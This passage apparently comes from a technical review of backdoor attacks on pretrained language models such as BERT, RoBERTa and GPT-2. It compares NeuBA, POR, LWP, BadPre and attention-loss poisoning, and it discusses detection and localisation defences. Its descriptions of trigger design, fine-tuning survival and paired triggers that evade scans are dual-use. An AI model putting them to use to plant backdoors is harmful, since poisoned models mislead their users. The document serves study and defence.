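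| Task | Target label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 96.7 ± 6.5 |
| | negative | 93.0 ± 13.7 | 99.7 ± 0.6 |
| Toxicity | toxic | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| | not toxic | 91.9 ± 16.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Spam | spam | 99.2 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| | not spam | 92.5 ± 14.5 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

The user would not have noticed the backdoor from the model's accuracy on clean inputs. On the sentiment task, the poisoned BERT scored 93.2% and the unpoisoned one 93.6%, while the poisoned RoBERTa scored 95.5% and the unpoisoned one 95.4%. On the other two tasks, the poisoned and unpoisoned models scored within 0.2 points of each other.

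RoBERTa is therefore not generally resistant to weight poisoning, whatever the reason for its missing EP results.

BERT's three lower scores make it look slightly harder to attack, but they almost certainly come from one bad run per task. For "not toxic", the average is 91.9 (91.92 before rounding). Five scores with that average, none above 100, can have a standard deviation of at most 16.16, and only if four are 100 and the fifth is about 60. Zhang and colleagues report 16.17. The other two low scores fit the same pattern, with one run at about 65, and so does RoBERTa's 96.7, with one run at about 84. Perhaps only a weak trigger happened to map to the label in question in those runs.

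Zhang and colleagues also used different triggers for the two models: mathematical symbols such as "≈" and "⊗" for BERT, and odd vocabulary entries such as "practition", "Kinnikuman" and "(?," for RoBERTa. They don't explain the choice, but a rare symbol that is one token in BERT may be several in RoBERTa's byte-level tokenizer. The table shows that both models are vulnerable to well-chosen triggers, but not which is more vulnerable to the same trigger.

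Later tests of NeuBA found much lower ASRs. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* reports that one trigger in the poisoned BERT published by Zhang and colleagues had an ASR of 98.7%, but the average over all six was only 31.0%. In the SynGhost experiments, NeuBA averaged 46.5% on SST-2 and 8.3% on AG's News. It exceeded 80% on three of 17 tasks, compared with eleven for POR.

Averaging probably explains much of this disagreement. A mean over all triggers includes the failures, while Zhang and colleagues counted only the best trigger for each label. The best trigger matters more for judging how exposed a model is, because an attacker who can query the model can try every trigger.

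Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, also describe NeuBA as only partly independent of the task and easy to erase by fine-tuning. Their own experiments are on image models, where none of NeuBA's fixed vectors fell in the region for the class "dog". The same could happen in a text task with many labels, but their tests don't show how often.

### POR on five other models

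A single trigger may have no effect in a long email, while ten copies would overwhelm a short sentence. For this reason *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* replaces the ASR with two other measures. "Effectiveness", $E$, is the smallest number of insertions that flips the model's prediction. "Stealthiness" is the share of the text that these insertions make up:

$$S = \frac{E \cdot l_t}{l_x}$$

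Here $l_t$ and $l_x$ are the lengths of the trigger and the text in characters. Lower values of both measures are better for the attacker, despite their names. If one "uw" flips the prediction for a 200-character review, $E$ is 1 and $S$ is 0.01.

The table shows the averages after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews of about 100 words each. $S$ is given as a percentage, and the models that needed the fewest insertions come first. XLNet is a Google model trained to predict words in varying orders, and DeBERTa and ALBERT are variants of BERT.

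| Model | $E$ for "cf" | $E$ for "uw" | $S$ for "cf" | $S$ for "uw" | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 94.70% |
| ALBERT | 1.75 | 1.08 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 93.50% |
| BART | 1.03 | 1.99 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 95.85% |
| RoBERTa | 1.62 | 3.13 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 94.80% |
| DeBERTa | 2.65 | 2.19 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 95.75% |

The attack works on all five models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa need the most insertions, about 2.4 on average over the two triggers, compared with 1.1 for XLNet.

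That is weak evidence of resistance, because it covers only two triggers and one task, with no measure of spread. $E$ also depends heavily on how the attacker trained the model. In a separate test on BERT, the average $E$ was 1.23 when each poisoned training text contained one copy of the trigger, and 10.09 when it contained nine. RoBERTa's 3.13 for "uw" might therefore be lower with different training.

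In BERT, POR mostly survived fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. $E$ began to rise for most triggers at around 128,000 reviews, and by 512,000 the backdoor no longer worked. When the same 8,000 reviews were repeated for 25 epochs, $E$ rose at first and then levelled off, so new examples evidently weaken the backdoor much more than repeated ones.

### Which triggers survive

Zhang and colleagues found that one of BERT's six triggers performed worse than the others, although it differed from them mainly in its token embedding. They suspected that it was too similar to words in the fine-tuning data. To test this, they linked each vocabulary entry to the 500 entries with the most similar embeddings. They then sorted tokens into four levels, with those that occur in the fine-tuning data in level 1, their neighbours in level 2, and so on, and tested six random triggers from each level.

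Level 1 triggers did far worse than the rest, averaging an attack success rate below 20% on the Enron emails. At higher levels, the average rose and the results varied less.

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor whose trigger occurs in ordinary training texts, because those texts have correct labels and each one trains the model to disregard the trigger. A trigger that never occurs in them can also become less effective if its embedding is close to that of a word that does, because a weight change that alters the response to one vector also alters the response to similar ones.

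The experiments with POR seem to contradict this. In one, nine ordinary words were planted as triggers in BERT before fine-tuning on 8,000 Amazon reviews. The word "the" occurred 40,124 times in those reviews and still had an $E$ of 1.72, while "useful" occurred 128 times and had an $E$ of 3.46. Relevance to the task made a bigger difference than frequency. "Bad" needed 14.8 insertions and "great" 8.40, but "can" needed only 2.13 and "have" 3.07. Fine-tuning for sentiment has to change how the model treats "bad" much more than how it treats "can".

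According to the same paper, the model produced the planted vector only when a text contained enough copies of "the". Yet an average review already had five, and inserting fewer than two more at random was enough to flip the prediction. The model may instead have learned to recognise a misplaced "the", which ordinary reviews seldom contain.

If so, the two sets of results agree fairly well. A backdoor survives best when the pattern that activates it is rare in the fine-tuning data and unrelated to the labels. A common word can meet both conditions if the attacker uses it in an unusual way, so searching only for rare words will miss some triggers.

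### Poisoning the shallow layers

Fine-tuning changes the upper layers of BERT more than the lower ones. Ordinary weight poisoning does too, because it computes the attacker's loss from the last layer's output, so the backdoor ends up in the part of the model that the user is about to change. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, compute the loss at every layer instead:

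$$L = \sum_i \Big[\, L_P\big(F(\hat h_i),\,y_t\big) + L_{FT}\big(F(h_i),\,y\big) \Big]$$

Here $\hat h_i$ and $h_i$ are the classification token's vectors after layer $i$ with and without the trigger, $y_t$ is the target label, and $y$ is the correct label. All layers share one classifier $F$, so even the first layer has to learn to respond to the trigger.

Because the formula contains labels, the attacker needs data from the user's task or a similar one. LWP therefore addresses forgetting but not the problem of an unknown task. When Cheng and colleagues used LWP with IMDB reviews to plant a backdoor in BERT, the ASR was 100% after fine-tuning on SST-2, which is also about films, but only 4.5% after fine-tuning on AG's News.

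Li and colleagues tested their attack, LWP, on BERT and compared it with ordinary poisoning and with the RIPPLES training method (without the borrowed embedding). All three survived fine-tuning on SST-2 at a learning rate of 0.00002. At 0.0001, which is higher than usual, LWP still had an ASR of 56.5%, compared with 18.0% for the RIPPLES training and 12.0% for ordinary poisoning. An unpoisoned model scored 8.9%, so the effect of ordinary poisoning had almost disappeared. LWP lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 89.5%.

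Li and colleagues looked for where the backdoor had survived by reading a prediction from the classification token after each layer of the fine-tuned model. The trigger still worked in the lower layers, and its effect faded only in the top few. The NeuBA backdoor seems to be closer to the output, since re-initialising BERT's pooler weakened it considerably.

Long texts were harder to attack. A backdoor planted using SST-2 had an attack success rate of 15.0% on IMDB when each review contained one trigger, and 55.7% when each contained ten.

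Li and colleagues also trained a version that responds to a pair of strings, such as "cf" and "bb", but not to either one alone. It worked almost as well on SST-2, with an ASR of 54.5%. A scan that inserts one vocabulary entry at a time would miss it, and testing every ordered pair from a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries would take about 900 million trials.

### Poisoning the pre-training task

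Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, attacked BERT's gap-filling task. They inserted rare strings such as "cf" into Wikipedia text as triggers and substituted random words for the ones BERT was supposed to recover. They then continued BERT's pre-training on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. The model learned to produce vectors that contain little information about the real content when a trigger is present.

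The attacker here wants wrong answers rather than a particular label, so Chen and colleagues measured the loss of performance on ten tasks. After fine-tuning, a trigger reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 51.3% on SST-2 and from 83.9% to 33.0% on MNLI, which has three classes. Both reduced accuracies are about what guessing would achieve. The main score for question answering fell less, from 75.0 to 60.9. Without triggers, most results were within about 1% of an unpoisoned model's, though accuracy on the small RTE dataset fell from 65.7% to 60.7%.

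However, the model probably labelled every MRPC pair containing a trigger "different" rather than guessing. On this task, which tests whether two sentences mean the same, its accuracy was 31.62% whether the trigger was in the first sentence or the second, and it identified no true paraphrases. If it was giving one fixed label, BadPre often has the same effect as NeuBA, although nobody chose the vector. The trigger replaces the content with something nearly constant, which the classifier turns into one label. An accuracy of 51% on SST-2 could then reflect an ASR near 100% for one label and near 0% for the other.

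A variant that replaced the hidden words with their antonyms did not transfer, and accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 92.3% with the trigger present. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because antonyms occur in the same contexts. "Good" and "bad", for example, can fill the same place in a sentence about a film, so the model had little to unlearn.

Chen and colleagues tested their attack only on BERT, but they expect it to work on other pre-trained models. It could probably work on RoBERTa and DistilBERT with few changes, since they are also trained to predict masked words. On GPT-2, the attack would have to corrupt next-token prediction instead.

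### Results at a 1% poisoning rate

Lyu and colleagues ran NeuBA, POR and LWP on the three encoders under the same conditions as their other attacks. These are the ASRs:

| Task and labels | Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dirty | NeuBA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| | POR | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.971 |
| | LWP | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Sentiment, clean | NeuBA | 0.221 | 0.128 | 0.182 |
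| | POR | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.152 |
| | LWP | 0.601 | 0.276 | 0.819 |
| Toxicity, clean | NeuBA | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.062 |
| | POR | 0.169 | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| | LWP | 0.133 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Topic, clean | NeuBA | 0.834 | 0.650 | 0.695 |
| | POR | 0.761 | 0.646 | 0.719 |
| | LWP | 0.756 | 0.795 | 0.718 |

NeuBA's score of 0.128 on RoBERTa is far from the near-perfect results of Zhang and colleagues, but the two experiments measure different things. The original NeuBA and POR attacks need no labels, so the term "clean-label" does not apply to them. Lyu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training for the final task, and they describe no later fine-tuning by an unsuspecting user. Their scores for NeuBA on sentiment are also within five points of those for the ordinary rare-word attack. The table is therefore better evidence about poisoned training data than about backdoors that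 survive someone else's fine-tuning.

Most of the clean-label scores for NeuBA and POR on sentiment are also low enough that ordinary errors could explain them. For example, RoBERTa has a clean accuracy of 0.936, so it could misclassify up to 12.8% of one class without any backdoor, and its score for NeuBA is also 12.8%.

LWP's three clean-label scores on sentiment, by contrast, are all well above what ordinary errors could produce, and they differ widely between models.

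### Could six layers explain DistilBERT's score?

LWP trains every layer to respond to the trigger. In DistilBERT, the first layer's response passes through only five more layers before reaching the classifier, compared with eleven in BERT. A shallow model might therefore be easier to attack this way, which would fit the scores of 0.819 and 0.601.

But RoBERTa has twelve layers, like BERT, and scores only 0.276. The 32-point gap between RoBERTa and BERT is larger than the 22-point gap between BERT and DistilBERT, so something other than depth has a strong effect.

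DistilBERT's lead also shrinks to five points on toxicity, and on topics it scores four points below BERT. A depth effect should not depend so much on the task. Gaps of this size between BERT and DistilBERT also occur in attacks that don't treat layers separately. The fixed-sentence attack on sentiment scores 13 points higher for DistilBERT than for BERT, while EP scores 35 points higher for BERT. Each score comes from only three runs, so one unusual run could account for much of the difference.

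The experiment also did not include a later round of fine-tuning, so it does not test the main reason for using LWP. The lower half of DistilBERT is only three layers deep, and fine-tuning might well change it more easily than the lower half of BERT. DistilBERT could then be easier to poison and also easier to clean. Testing this would require versions of BERT that differ only in depth, each poisoned with LWP and then fine-tuned on clean data.

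### Evidence for GPT-2

Lyu and colleagues left all three attacks out of their GPT-2 experiments, and none of the four original papers reports GPT-2 results. The closest evidence comes from SynGhost, which also ties triggers to output vectors. Its triggers are five sentence structures. Training, rather than the attacker, determines the vectors by pulling together those of texts with the same structure and pushing apart those of texts with different structures.

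After fine-tuning on a set of offensive tweets, the best trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On the Lingspam emails, its ASR was 100% on BERT and RoBERTa and 94.4% on GPT-2. GPT-2 lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy on each task. The ASR was 100% on both tasks for three larger decoders, with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

A decoder can evidently carry this kind of backdoor into a new task. But Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the middle and upper layers of the GPT models, so anything stored in the lower layers was left unchanged. Their results don't show how well such a backdoor would survive in GPT-2 if the user trained all the weights.

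## Attention to the trigger and how it differs by model

A trigger can change BERT's prediction only if attention carries its influence to the first token, whose vector the classifier uses. Some heads in a backdoored BERT put almost all their attention on the trigger, although many heads with ordinary attention weights could in principle carry its influence. Researchers have used this pattern to strengthen backdoors and to detect them.

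### How much attention a token receives

Each row of the attention table $A$ sums to 1, and column $j$ shows how strongly all the tokens (including token $j$ itself) draw on token $j$. Lyu and colleagues take the average of that column:

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{i,j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. The averages for all tokens also sum to 1, so a typical token receives $1/n$. In clean reviews the measured average was about 0.04, which fits texts of about 25 tokens.

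The researchers add up the attention weights of a trigger's tokens, so an eight-token trigger sentence in a 32-token text would score 0.25 even if attention were uniform. Scores for triggers of different lengths are not comparable without a correction for length.

The table shows average attention in a clean BERT and in one with a rare-word backdoor for sentiment, both tested on reviews containing the trigger.

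| Token and heads | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, all heads | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Trigger, top 1% of heads | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens, all heads | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Other tokens, top 1% of heads | 0.077 | 0.077 |

BERT has 144 heads, so the top 1% is one or two heads. Picking the heads with the highest scores raises the result in any model, which is why even the clean BERT reaches 0.210. The backdoor's effect is the increase from 0.210 to 0.890.

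The change also affects many more than those one or two heads. Summed over 144 heads, attention to the trigger is about 18 in the backdoored model and 6 in the clean one. Two heads with attention of 0.890 account for less than 2 of the extra 12, so more than a dozen heads must have shifted attention towards the trigger.

When the input doesn't contain the trigger, the backdoored model's attention averages are practically the same as the clean model's, so an inspector who doesn't know the trigger will see nothing unusual in them.

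### Which heads shift

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) had already found the pattern in many BERT models in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. They looked for heads in which a large share of the tokens give their highest weight to the same token, and sorted these heads by what they focus on in clean text: sentiment words such as "brilliant", separators (BERT's special tokens, commas and full stops), or other words. They then inserted the trigger and checked whether the focus moved to it, a shift they call drifting.

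On IMDB reviews, at least one separator head drifted in 86% of the backdoored models but only 1% of the clean ones. The figures were 79% and 10% for heads focused on sentiment words, and 81% and 18% for heads focused on other words. On SST-2, 28% of clean models had a drifting head focused on other words, so one such head is weak evidence of a backdoor.

The backdoored IMDB models had about 26 drifting heads on average, out of 96 in the study's version of BERT. More than half were separator heads, and most were in the last three layers. Separator heads may be easy to redirect because they may not need the attention they give to separators. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and putting them on a separator may do no harm.

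### Forcing heads to attend to the trigger

These observations leave open whether concentrated attention helps a backdoor or is just a by-product of one. Lyu and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper by adding a term to the training loss, the Trojan Attention Loss:

$$L_{tal} = -\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x^*\in D_p}\;\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(h)}_{i,t}(x^*)$$

$D_p$ is the set of poisoned texts, $t$ is the trigger's position, and $H$ is the number of heads that the method picks at random in each layer. The part after the first sum is the average attention to the trigger in those heads. The minus sign makes the loss fall as this attention rises, to a minimum of −1 when every chosen head attends only to the trigger. The loss does not apply to clean texts.

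An attacker using this method must control the training process as well as poison the data. The experiment keeps the data, labels and triggers the same and changes only the added loss on attention. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with this loss for sentiment analysis with clean labels and a 1% poisoning rate.

| Attack with the added loss | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
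| Rare word | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Fixed sentence | 1.000 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Generated sentence | 0.996 | 0.902 | 0.861 | not run |
| Style | 0.491 | 0.748 | 0.522 | 0.702 |
| Syntax | 0.439 | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.513* |
| EP | 0.995 | not run | 0.999 | 0.697 |
| RIPPLES | 0.999 | 0.971* | 0.994 | not run |
| NeuBA | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.955 | not run |
| POR | 1.000 | 0.414* | 0.996 | not run |
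| LWP | 0.945 | 0.346 | 1.000 | not run |

\* Clean accuracy is below 0.85.

The added loss improves the rare-word attack most. Without it, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 0.2 on the encoders and 0.403 on GPT-2. GPT-2's clean accuracy is also normal this time, at 0.915, so the backdoor is real. On BERT, the ASR passed 0.90 after two epochs, a level it did not reach in 50 epochs of ordinary training.

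BERT's ASR also rose as the researchers adjusted the loss to make the chosen heads attend more to the trigger, and it was high once those heads gave the trigger more than about 60% of their attention. Using anywhere from two to twelve heads per layer made little difference.

With clean labels, the model can normally predict the label from the review alone. But if many heads attend only to the trigger, less information from the review reaches the classification token, so the model may have to rely on the trigger to predict the label correctly. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

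The loss helps much less with style and syntax triggers, which have no single token to attend to. If every word of a rewritten text counted as the trigger, each row's attention weights on it would already sum to 1, and the loss would have no effect.

### The exceptions on RoBERTa

RoBERTa's ASR of 0.414 for POR may not come from a working backdoor. Its clean accuracy in that experiment is 0.804, compared with 0.938 without the added loss. If two of the three training runs were normal, the third had a clean accuracy of about 0.54, close to guessing. If that run collapsed and classified nearly everything as "negative", its ASR would be near 1, and the other two runs would average only 0.12 given the published 0.414.

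POR also scores lower on RoBERTa in the other two tasks, where RoBERTa's clean accuracy is normal. It reaches 0.635 on toxicity and 0.857 on topics, compared with at least 0.97 on both for BERT and DistilBERT. NeuBA, which also ties triggers to fixed vectors, exceeds 0.99 on RoBERTa in all three tasks, so a general resistance to concentrated attention can't explain POR's lower scores. The two attacks use different triggers, and POR's include long words such as "serendipity" and "Descartes", which RoBERTa's tokenizer may split into several pieces. That might make them harder to learn, but this is only a guess.

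It would not explain the result for LWP, whose triggers are short strings like those of the rare-word attack. LWP scores 0.346 on RoBERTa and 1.000 on DistilBERT. The RoBERTa score is only seven points higher than without the loss, though the model's clean accuracy is normal. The gap between RoBERTa and DistilBERT depends on the task. On topics, RoBERTa scores 0.849 and BERT 0.833, and on toxicity none of the three encoders exceeds 0.480.

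On the other tasks, GPT-2 responds less to the trigger than the encoders do. With the added loss, the rare word scores at least 0.969 on every encoder for both toxicity and topics, but on GPT-2 it scores 0.798 for toxicity and 0.886 for topics. The gap is similar for the fixed sentence.

### One layer at a time

Lyu and colleagues also applied the loss to one layer of BERT at a time, using three clean-label attacks on sentiment classification. The table gives the average ASR for groups of neighbouring layers.

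| Attack | All layers together | 1–4 | 5–7 | 8–10 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.000 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| EP | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Generated sentence | 0.996 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

No single layer performs as well as all twelve together. The best single-layer results are 0.812 for the rare word (layer 8), 0.772 for EP (layer 9) and 0.815 for the generated sentence (layer 10).

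The drop after layer 10 is probably due to BERT's design. The classifier uses only the first token's output from layer 12, so only the first row of that layer's attention table can affect the prediction. The loss averages over all the rows, so in a text of 25 tokens, 24 of the rows it averages have no effect on the prediction. In layers 8 to 10, the other tokens can still pick up the trigger's influence and pass it to the first token in a later layer.

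The EP attack scored 0.885 without the loss that forces attention to the trigger, higher than with the loss applied to any single layer. For six of the twelve layers, applying the loss also made the generated sentence do worse than usual. Perhaps forcing attention in one layer keeps training from finding a better solution that uses several.

The test doesn't separate the effect of the heads' location from the effect of their number, since one layer contains only a twelfth of them. A fairer version would compare twelve heads in one layer with one head in each of twelve layers.

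### Why GPT-2's scores are lower by design

GPT-2's causal mask sets the weight of every later token to zero, so the tokens before a trigger can't attend to it. Take a text of five tokens with the trigger in third place. In an encoder, all five tokens can attend to the trigger. In GPT-2 only the third, fourth and fifth can, and even if they attend to nothing else, the average is

$$\bar a_3 = \frac{0+0+1+1+1}{5} = \frac{3}{5}$$

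If the trigger is at position $t$ in a text of $n$ tokens, the highest possible average is $(n-t+1)/n$. The mask also changes the score of an ordinary token. The table shows both effects for the five-token text.

| Position of the trigger | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible average, encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highest possible average, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
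| Uniform attention, encoder | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uniform attention, GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

For a trigger placed at random in texts of 25 tokens, GPT-2's average attention to the trigger can be at most 0.52. GPT-2 therefore cannot reach BERT's 0.890, however much it depends on the trigger. A table of average attention would make GPT-2 look less affected than BERT even if the two backdoors worked equally well.

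Dividing by the number of tokens that can attend to the trigger, $n-t+1$, removes this limit. If the three tokens in the example each give the trigger a weight of 0.9, the score rises from 0.54 to 0.9, the same as in an encoder where every token gives the trigger that weight.

Another distortion remains because GPT-2 attends heavily to the first position in any text. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this in the clean 124-million-parameter model on texts of 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the text gave the first position 0.563 of their attention on average, compared with 0.034 if attention were uniform. They left out the first half because early tokens have few others to attend to, which inflates the score.

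The score depends little on which word comes first. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the first word's embedding to zero, the score stayed at 0.561, but when they gave it the second position's vector, the score fell to 0.017. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the general pattern to the mask, since the first token is the only one that every position in the text can attend to. A trigger at the start of a text would therefore seem to attract most of the attention even in a clean GPT-2, while a trigger anywhere else has to compete with the first position.

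The score of a clean model of the same type, with the trigger in the same places, would serve as a baseline for attention, as the ASR floor does for ASR. An evaluator could also measure only the attention from the token that the classifier uses, which is the first in BERT and the last in GPT-2. Each of these tokens can attend to the whole text, so GPT-2's causal mask does not limit the measurement. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the mask problem in a similar way for larger decoders, by measuring only the attention from generated tokens back to the prompt.

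The causal mask may also explain part of GPT-2's weaker response to the Trojan Attention Loss. The formula averages over all $n$ rows of the attention matrix, including those for tokens before the trigger, which can't attend to it. The loss therefore increases attention to the trigger less when the trigger comes late in the input.

Differences in size and design also complicate comparisons between encoders. DistilBERT has only 72 heads, so the "top 1%" of its heads is less than one head. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) found that ALBERT's scores for suspicious tokens were lower and closer together than BERT's, and they had to set a different threshold for it.

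### Does attention carry the backdoor?

Some attention has to carry the trigger's influence, but whether the unusual concentration of attention on the trigger matters is an open question. Attention weights alone don't measure influence, because a head's output also depends on the tokens' value vectors. A trigger with a weight of 0.9 in one head can have less effect than a trigger with a weight of 0.1 in another, if its value vector is close to zero in the first head and long in the second.

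Lyu and colleagues tested this in 2022 by disabling all the drifting heads. Accuracy on triggered inputs rose by 31 percentage points on IMDB, 23 on SST-2, 32 on Yelp and 22 on Amazon. The SST-2 models had an ASR of 99.99% before the heads were disabled, so about three-quarters of the triggered reviews still got the wrong label afterward. The researchers describe drifting as the main cause of the backdoor's effect, but these results fit a partial cause better. The improvement may even overstate the role of these heads, because a model so damaged that it only guessed would also get half of the triggered reviews right.

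Newer experiments give stronger evidence that attention matters. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaced the attention weights of one head at a time with uniform ones in Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder with about 7 billion parameters. The head could still pass on information but not select tokens. In the most sensitive layers, changing a single head lowered the ASR by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger.

Jin and colleagues retrained suspicious heads in BERT to imitate the attention of heads they considered safe. For a rare-word backdoor in a sentiment task, this step alone cut the ASR from 99.7% to 18.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by nine points, so it damaged more than the backdoor. The ASR of a sentence-structure backdoor fell by a similar amount, from 94.2% to 15.0%. Such triggers spread attention over many tokens, so attention can evidently matter without concentrating on one word.

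The heads that respond to a trigger may also be used to process normal inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines decoders in which a trigger switches the output to another language. The researchers copied the outputs of individual heads from one run of the model into another to find which heads mattered for the trigger and which for producing that language normally. Of the heads that mattered for either, 18% to 43% mattered for both. If BERT's backdoors also share heads with normal processing, disabling those heads would harm normal predictions too.

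### Attention combined with gradients

Das and colleagues combine attention with a measure of how sensitive the prediction is to each token. They average the attention tables of all heads and layers, add up each column, and subtract the mean of the column sums, which is always 1. They then compute the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the token's embedding, and divide its length by the average for the text. The product of the two is the token's score:

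$$s_k = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar A_{i,k} - 1\Big)\cdot\frac{\lVert \partial \ell/\partial e_k\rVert}{\bar g}$$

Here $\bar A$ is the averaged attention table, $\ell$ is the score of the predicted class, $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient length.

The attention and gradient measures tend to be wrong about different tokens. Suppose a full stop has an attention term of 4 and a gradient term of 0.3, and the word "dull" has 0.4 and 3. Multiplying the two terms gives 1.2 for each. A trigger with terms of 3 and 4 scores 12, so it stands out even though the full stop has more attention.

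X-GRAAD, a defence that works well on most of the encoders the researchers tested, uses this product to score tokens. On AG's News, they compared the product with attention alone and gradients alone in BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT by garbling the most suspicious tokens and measuring how often the attack still worked (the attack success rate, or ASR). The product gave the lowest ASR in all three models, against both the ordinary rare-word attack and RIPPLES. This suggests that the product locates triggers better than either measure alone, although the test shows this only indirectly.

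The scores also show that a model may learn only part of a trigger. When the trigger was "a crimson echo", BERT relied mainly on "crimson", and when it was "james bond", mainly on "bond".

A token or component can score high without controlling the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some internal features of larger decoders rank high on a gradient-based measure, yet changing them does not control the backdoor. These features may only help produce the final output.

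Concentrated attention also doesn't show which weights the attacker changed. EP changes only the trigger's embedding, not the attention matrices, but the new embedding gives the trigger a different key, which can draw more attention to it. In GPT-2, ablations in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) suggest that the backdoor relies on early feed-forward blocks rather than attention.

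## Finding which weights hold the backdoor

"Where is the backdoor?" can mean which weights the attack changed, which parts of the network the trigger's signal passes through, or which parts someone has to replace to remove the backdoor. The answers can differ even for one backdoor in one model.

In embedding poisoning (EP), the attacker changes only the trigger's row in the embedding table, but the signal then travels through attention, feed-forward blocks and the classifier, which the attacker left unchanged. Restoring the row removes the backdoor, but disabling the attention heads that carry the signal might also stop it from working. A researcher who disabled only the heads and saw the attack success rate (ASR) fall could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the backdoor was in the heads.

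If a clean copy of the model exists, subtracting its weights from the suspect ones shows what the attacker changed. With EP, only a single row differs. Most other attacks retrain the whole network, so nearly every weight differs slightly and the subtraction doesn't show which differences produce the backdoor. Researchers then have to swap, reset or disable parts of the model and measure how the backdoor is affected.

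### Swapping parts between a clean and a poisoned BERT

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* reports a swap of this kind for POR, the attack that ties each trigger to a fixed output vector. The researchers exchanged the embedding layers of a poisoned BERT and a clean one to make two hybrids. They ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through all four models and compared the output vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

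| Hybrid | Texts | Similarity to poisoned BERT | Similarity to clean BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned embeddings, clean layers | clean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | triggered | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| Clean embeddings, poisoned layers | clean | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| | triggered | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On triggered texts, each hybrid behaves like the model that supplied its transformer layers. The poisoned layers produce the attacker's vector even with clean embeddings, but the poisoned embeddings don't produce it with clean layers. Training did change the embeddings, since the poisoned embeddings alone lower the similarity to clean BERT to 0.97, but it didn't put the backdoor in them. The researchers' conclusion that POR modifies the layers instead of the embeddings is therefore slightly too strong.

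The same swap on a BERT model backdoored with EP would have to give the opposite result, since EP doesn't change the layers. So two attacks on the same architecture can put the backdoor in different parts of the model.

In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) repeated the swap with BadCSE, an attack that uses contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar vectors to related sentences and dissimilar vectors to unrelated ones. In one version of the attack, the model learns to give a triggered sentence the vector of the same sentence without the trigger, multiplied by −1. The hybrids again behaved like the models that supplied their layers. But the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of 200 triggered sentences, without any measurements.

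Both swaps are coarse. The layers hold about 85 million of BERT's 110 million parameters, so tracing the backdoor to the layers rules out only about 25 million. Swapping one layer at a time would narrow the location further, but neither paper reports doing so.

The POR researchers used attention maps to examine the signal's path. One of their triggers was "uw", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "u" and "##w". In the poisoned model, "u" attended to "##w" in the first three layers, and the classification token attended strongly to "u" in layers 7 to 12. Inserting "u" alone never produced the attacker's vector, however often they repeated it. The lower layers therefore seem to assemble the trigger from its pieces, and the upper layers seem to pass it to the token that the classifier uses. Attention maps can only suggest such a path, because attention weights are a poor measure of influence,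 but studies of much larger decoders have found a similar sequence using stronger methods.

### Two training methods, one BERT

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the attack method determines which weights hold the backdoor. They compared layerwise weight poisoning (LWP), which trains every layer to respond to the trigger, with the RIPPLES training method, which computes its loss only from the last layer. Both attacks targeted BERT on the same sentiment task.

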